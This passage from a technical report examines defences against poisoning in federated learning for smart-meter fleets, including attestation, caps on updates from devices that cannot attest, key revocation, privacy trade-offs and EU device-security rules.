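Zero-knowledge proofs of training therefore stop model poisoning but not data poisoning, because the attacker can still choose the data. They are useful even so, since data poisoning did less damage than model poisoning in the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

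The same gap appears when a client is too weak to train and passes the work to other machines. *SoK*, a November 2026 survey of such arrangements for IoT devices, covers one in which several computers train on data that none of them can read. It rates the correctness of the training as supported, but the validity of the data owner's input as only "limited".

To close the gap, the proof would have to include evidence of where each reading came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties its proofs to records of where the training data came from, but someone trustworthy has to create those records. In a fleet of meters, each meter's sensor could sign every reading, and the proof could confirm the signatures without revealing the readings. The sensor would then need a signing key that malware can't copy or misuse, so the meter would still need protected hardware.

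## How can operators run a fleet in which some clients cannot attest?

SLAPP and Sentinel both need protected hardware, so neither works on an older meter that keeps its key in ordinary flash. A utility that wants to include such meters in training must decide how much influence to give an update that is signed but carries no evidence about the device. Most documented practice comes from Google and concerns phones.

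### What Google's systems check

Google wanted phones to take part in training anonymously, so the server could not ask users to log in. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore relied on Android's attestation, which can show that a phone is genuine without showing whose it is. They expected it to give only "some protection" against poisoning, and they did not address manipulation through uncompromised phones.

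*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) compares past practice at Google and elsewhere with a goal for 2025 and after. It describes checking which code a device actually runs as "possible but difficult" up to 2024. The goal is for client and server software to verify each other's integrity through remote attestation and confirm each other's identity through a certificate system, ideally run by an independent party.

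Google has since deployed the server's half of that goal. It first used the method, called confidential federated analytics, in its Gboard keyboard, as Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes. It later applied the method to the Recorder app on Pixel phones, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, explain how a phone decides whether to upload its data:

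1. A key service runs in a TEE on Google's servers. The phone checks that the service's software appears in a public log.
2. The phone also checks that the log contains the access policy, a list of the programs that may process its data.
3. It encrypts its data with the key service's public key, ties the data to the policy and uploads them.
4. The key service attests each processing program and gives the decryption key only to programs on the list.

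The phone therefore has to verify only one server, and outsiders can read the published source code to see what happens to the data.

None of these steps tests whether the uploaded data are true. Cheu and colleagues say the key service does not preclude "Sybil inputs", meaning uploads from clients that an attacker invented or controls. They rely on differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published result reveals very little about any single upload. An honest user keeps that protection even if every other upload is fake, but the noise does not remove the fake uploads from the result.

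In *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (September 2026), Daly, Xiao and colleagues reported that Google now trains Gboard models in a similar way. Phones upload encrypted training examples instead of doing the training themselves, and TEEs on the server compute the model. The chain of trust they describe runs from the phone to the server and does not depend on Android's attestation, though Google may well still use it to screen phones.

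If training moves to the server's TEEs, a hijacked client can still upload false examples (data poisoning), but it cannot submit an arbitrary update (model poisoning), because the TEEs calculate every update. This protection lasts only as long as the TEEs are not compromised. In exchange, users have to let their raw data leave the phone, although in encrypted form.

### Why phone attestation does not carry over to microcontrollers

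*Platform Attestation in Consumer Devices*, by Niemi, Nayani and colleagues, surveys attestation services for Windows computers and for Samsung, Android, Huawei and Apple devices. In each case, the operating system or device vendor runs the verifier. An online service checking a phone receives a short verdict, so it doesn't have to interpret the evidence or maintain an "enormous database" of hashes for approved software.

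A meter's microcontroller often lacks the protected hardware these services need. The services also work only with their own operating systems, and a chip with 256 KB of memory cannot run Android.

Adding the hardware would not be enough, because no central company knows what software a meter should contain. Millions of phones run the same few versions of an operating system, with apps kept separate from it. A microcontroller, by contrast, typically runs one firmware image, in which the meter's maker combines the application, the network code and perhaps a small operating system. Arm and the chip maker can vouch for their own parts but have never seen the finished image. Linux boards have a similar problem, since each maker assembles its own version of Linux.

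The utility therefore has to run a verifier or pay someone else to, and it needs reference values from every maker. The task is smaller than for phones. A fleet with four meter models and six approved firmware versions for each needs 24 sets of reference values. But if a maker goes out of business, there may be nobody left to supply values for a patched version.

### Client attestation and server attestation

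Client attestation lets the operator check the devices, while server attestation lets the devices check the operator's server, usually to protect their owners' privacy. Recent work on federated learning has concentrated on server attestation, but an attested server will still average a poisoned update into the model.

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) considers an operator that can restart its own TEE from an old saved state and repeat a round with different clients, which may reveal a user's contribution. In the paper's design, the TEE must produce a proof of its current state in every round, and a random group of clients checks the proof before the TEE releases any result. The operator may control some clients, but it can't choose which clients check the proof, so the chance of a false proof passing can be as low as one in 100 million.

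That guarantee depends on how many clients are corrupt, and Takagi and Hasegawa assume a trusted certificate system that keeps the corrupt share below a limit. Suppose, as a simplification, that a false proof passes only if all eight randomly chosen auditors are corrupt. If 10% of clients are corrupt, the chance is one in 100 million. If an attacker has copied the keys of half the fleet and works with the operator, the chance rises to one in 256. Stolen client keys can weaken a defence against a dishonest server. The design also doesn't restrict what corrupt clients contribute, and the attacker supplies their updates even in the ideal system that Takagi and Hasegawa use as their security standard.

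A related problem is that an operator that controls the messages going into a TEE can block some clients' updates. If it can also reset the TEE, it can repeat client selection until it likes the result. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by spreading the aggregation over several servers with TEEs. With three servers, the one that leads a round needs confirmation from two, so at least one honest server has reported which updates it received. The team tested the system on 50 cloud machines with up to 3,400 clients.

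In a fleet of identical devices, one shared flaw can produce more hostile clients than a robust aggregation rule tolerates. Running the rule inside a TEE stops the operator from tampering with it but doesn't raise that limit. DIST-FL assumes that clients have authenticated themselves, and Wu and colleagues treat attacks by clients as a separate matter that standard robust aggregation inside the TEE can "readily" neutralise, which is too optimistic for such a fleet.

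Lei, Abid and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice in a farm deployment described in *Private Computation Space*. They ran federated learning on Raspberry Pi boards for six months at three sites in New York and for ten months with data from ten weather stations in California. Before training, each board requests and checks an attestation report from the server, but the server does not request one from the boards. The team assumes that participants are not malicious, because a farmer who poisons the model would get worse predictions. That assumption is sensible for farmers, but not for someone who has taken over a farmer's board. The team also puts physical compromise of farm devices out of scope.

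Not every system focuses on servers. Sentinel, by Zhang and colleagues, checks clients' training before the server uses their updates. According to Daly and colleagues (2026), Intel's OpenFL can have the server's TEE validate the code that ran in clients' TEEs. However, OpenFL uses Intel's SGX, which microcontrollers don't have.

### Should the server exclude clients that cannot attest?

Excluding every client that can't attest is the simplest policy, and it stops those clients from influencing the model. But the excluded clients may differ from the rest. Suppose 40% of a utility's meters are too old to attest, and most of them are in older buildings with electric heating. If households with the old meters use an average of 1.6 kWh in the peak hour and the others use 1.0 kWh, the true average is 1.24 kWh. A model trained only on the newer meters would predict 1.0 kWh, which is about 19% too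 low.

Wu and colleagues measured a similar effect while studying what a dishonest server could do. They trained an image classifier with 50 clients per round from a pool of 100. When the server left out 25 clients that had pictures of trucks, the model became poor at recognising trucks. A utility that excluded old meters for security reasons could damage its model in the same way, even with no attacker.

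Excluding a client does more harm in a small fleet. Lei and colleagues used differential privacy at the three New York sites, and the noise was tolerable only when they averaged it over all three. If one site's board had failed an attestation requirement, the remaining two would probably not have produced a usable private model. In California, averaging after every eight updates gave good results, but averaging after three or fewer made the model collapse.

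Excluding clients that cannot attest also adds to the biases federated learning already has. In Google's older system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese language model over 38 days. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished. The server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular times. With the new system, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

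An operator can measure how excluding old meters from training affects the model's accuracy on those households by keeping the meters in the evaluation. Google's 2019 system could send devices a model to train or a finished model to test on their own data. A utility could likewise have old meters test the finished model and report only its error. If the typical error is twice as high on old meters as on new ones, the model is missing something important about those households. A hijacked meter could report a false error, but this would distort only the error statistics, not the model's weights.

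### Capping their influence or averaging them separately

The utility can instead accept updates from old meters but limit their effect. Suppose a round has 100 clients, of which 40 can't attest, and the server caps each update at size 1. With a server learning rate of 1, those 40 clients can shift the model by at most 0.40, even if an attacker controls all of them. Lowering their cap to 0.25 reduces that limit to 0.10.

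A lower cap affects only large changes. An honest household whose change has size 0.2 keeps all its influence, while one whose change has size 1 keeps a quarter of it. The households that lose the most influence are therefore those for which the current model works worst, and the utility may most need to learn from them.

The server can also average the two groups separately. Let A be the average change from clients that attest and B the average from those that can't:

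W ← W + η · ((1 − λ) · A + λ · B)

The operator chooses the weight λ (lambda), and the server caps the size of B at C. The second group can then shift the model by at most ηλC, however many of its members are hostile. This limit is useful because a shared flaw may turn all the old meters hostile at once.

Separate averages also work with secure aggregation, since the server needs only the sum for each group and can cap B without seeing any individual update. But unless something also limits each client, a single hostile meter could use up the group's entire allowance.

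The strictest form of separation is to train two models. An attack on the old meters then can't affect the new meters' model, but neither model learns from the other group's data. For the round with 100 clients, the choices compare as follows:

| Policy for the 40 clients | Largest shift they can cause | What honest households lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 0 | All influence on the model |
| Same cap as the others (1) | 0.40 | Nothing extra |
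| Lower cap (0.25) | 0.10 | Part of any large change |
| Separate average, λ = 0.1 | 0.10 | Three quarters of their normal weight |
| Separate model | 0 on the other group's model | The benefit of the other group's data |

These figures are worst-case limits, not measurements, and they don't show how accurate each model would be. A small shift may still be enough for a backdoor that targets rare inputs. If old and new meters serve similar households, excluding the old ones does little harm and is probably the best policy. If the households differ, a lower cap is a better starting point, and separate averages make more sense when most of the old meters run the same firmware.

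Under any of these policies, clients that attest need a cap too, because a valid report does not guarantee that their readings are true. The server also has to prevent downgrades. Malware on a new meter might falsely claim that the meter can't attest, so that it joins the less strictly checked group. The register of meters should record which meter models can attest, and the server should reject any update from those meters that lacks a report.

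Google's new design suggests another option for meters too weak to prove their training. Such a meter could encrypt its readings and upload them to an attested server, which would train on its behalf. Five days of hourly readings, at four bytes each, take up only 480 bytes. The meter would have to check the server's evidence before uploading, and households would have to accept that their readings leave the building. Someone with a copied key could still upload invented readings, so operators would still need the cap.

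### Expiry, duplicates and revocation

Whatever the policy, every meter should have its own key, so that the operator can block a single identity. The damage from a stolen key then depends on how long it works. If the server runs r rounds per day and picks each client with probability p, someone who holds a working key for T days can expect to take part in

r · p · T

rounds. With one round per hour and a 1% chance of selection, a key that works for a year gives the attacker about 88 rounds. A credential that expires after a week gives fewer than two.

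Expiry helps only if the attacker can't renew the credential. A new meter can attest before each renewal, but an old one has to renew with a key that the attacker may also have copied.

Very short credential lifetimes cause trouble for devices with poor connections. In one week of Lei and colleagues' deployment, the California stations were available only 52.3% of the time. If a sensor's credential expires while the sensor is offline, the operator needs another way to readmit it. A recovery procedure that accepts the expired key would also accept anyone who had stolen it, and sending a technician is expensive. An operator might therefore choose a lifetime a few times longer than the usual outage.

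The server can catch a copied key before it expires by checking whether two devices are using the same identity. Meter 17, for example, might send conflicting updates in one round or have two connections open at once. The server can also give each client a new random number at the end of a session and ask for it at the start of the next. If a thief connects in between, the real meter will return an outdated number. None of these signs appears if the real meter is broken or retired.

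A duplicate doesn't prove theft, because a meter may resend its update after losing the connection, or a technician may have restored an old backup. The server can ignore identical copies and suspend the identity when the contents conflict. An attacker with many stolen keys could provoke such conflicts to keep honest meters out, so operators should investigate a sudden wave of suspensions as a possible attack.

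Revocation is easier in federated learning than on the web, where notice of a revoked certificate has to reach millions of browsers. A federated learning server is usually the only party that checks client keys, so it can mark meter 17 as revoked in its register and reject that meter's next update. If meters attest with passports that last a day, the server also has to check the register in each round.

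Revocation does not undo earlier damage. If the utility discovers that someone copied a key three weeks ago, the model already contains that client's updates. The safest response is to retrain from a version saved before the theft. Subtracting the bad updates would require a record of them, and other clients would still have computed their later updates from the altered model. Bonawitz and colleagues deliberately kept no log of individual updates, because someone inside the data centre could have attacked it.

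### Accountability and privacy

That missing log reflects a wider conflict between tracing attacks and protecting privacy. Records of which client sent which update would help an operator find out who poisoned a model, but they would also let the operator, or anyone who broke into its systems, study individual households.

Anonymous attestation hides which client took part. With direct anonymous attestation, which the TPM 2.0 standard supports, an issuer certifies a secret f in each device. The device can later prove that it has a certified secret without revealing which one. It can also calculate a pseudonym for a label that the server chooses:

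P = H(label)^f

The device does this in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly recover f from P. A device always produces the same pseudonym for the same label, but an unrelated one for a different label.

The label determines how much the server can trace. If the label is the round number, the server can detect two updates from one key in the same round but cannot follow a client from round to round. If the label stays the same for the whole training task, the server can recognise a client that repeatedly sends suspicious updates and block its pseudonym, but it also builds a history of that household.

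Anonymity also makes revocation harder. If investigators find a stolen key f on an attacker's computer, the server can calculate that key's pseudonym for any label and reject it. If they have only a suspicious update, the remaining clients may have to prove that their keys did not sign it, which takes extra computation in every session and could burden a microcontroller.

Secure aggregation hides the contents of an update but not its sender. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how Google combines it with TEEs so that individual values never appear in the server's memory, even inside the TEE. Each device can submit its data in a single message, whereas earlier protocols required it to stay online for several steps. But if the total looks wrong, the operator can't inspect individual contributions to find the cause.

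A TEE that decrypts each update gives the operator more control. The program inside can check the client's signature and any proof of execution, cap the update or calculate a median, and release only the combined result. It could also report that it rejected meter 17 without revealing what the meter sent. But if someone breaks into the TEE, all the updates it is processing may leak. Gascón and Raykova added cryptographic aggregation because researchers regularly find new ways to extract information from TEEs.

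A utility already knows where its meters are and who pays the bills, so anonymous attestation would hide little from it. The readings are more sensitive because they can reveal when people are at home. It therefore makes more sense for the utility to identify each meter openly and protect the contents of its update. Anonymous attestation may suit makers of consumer devices better if they have no other reason to know who their users are.

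### Do the rules require a hardware root of trust?

Three European texts set the main general requirements for connected devices. None of them requires a hardware root of trust or remote attestation.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Stored keys | Device integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 303 645 | Voluntary standard for consumer devices, first published as a European standard in 2020 and revised in September 2024 | The device must store sensitive security parameters securely | Recommends secure boot |
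| EN 18031 | Supports EU radio equipment rules that have applied since 1 August 2025 | Secure storage for keys, and generally no shared factory keys | Requires protection for stored security data and for updates |
| Cyber Resilience Act | In force since 10 December 2024; most duties apply from 11 December 2027 | Protection against unauthorised access, according to risk | Protection of programs and settings against unauthorised changes |

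ETSI EN 303 645 lists TEEs and secure elements as suitable places to store secrets and a hardware root of trust as one way to support secure boot, but it requires none of them. It forbids manufacturers from hard-coding critical secrets in a device's source code, and it requires the keys that protect updates and communication with associated services to be unique to each device. Giving every client the same master key would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

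The European Commission accepted the three parts of EN 18031 in January 2025, with some restrictions. A maker that follows the accepted parts can presume its product meets the corresponding legal requirements, but may also demonstrate compliance another way. The rules cover radio equipment that can connect to the internet, so they can apply to a meter with a mobile connection but not to one that uses only a cable. A maker can choose software protection if it can justify that choice for the product's intended environment.

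The Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of hardware and software. Under its 2024 timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. The design requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and generally don't affect products sold before then unless someone substantially modifies them. Meters sold in 2026 could therefore stay in a utility's fleet through the 2030s without ever having to meet those requirements.

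The Act classes smart meter gateways and secure elements as critical products, which subjects them to stricter assessment but does not by itself require a particular chip. National rules can be more specific. Germany, for example, requires a certified security module in its smart meter gateways. Where no such rule applies, a utility that wants hardware-protected keys has to ask for them in the purchase contract.
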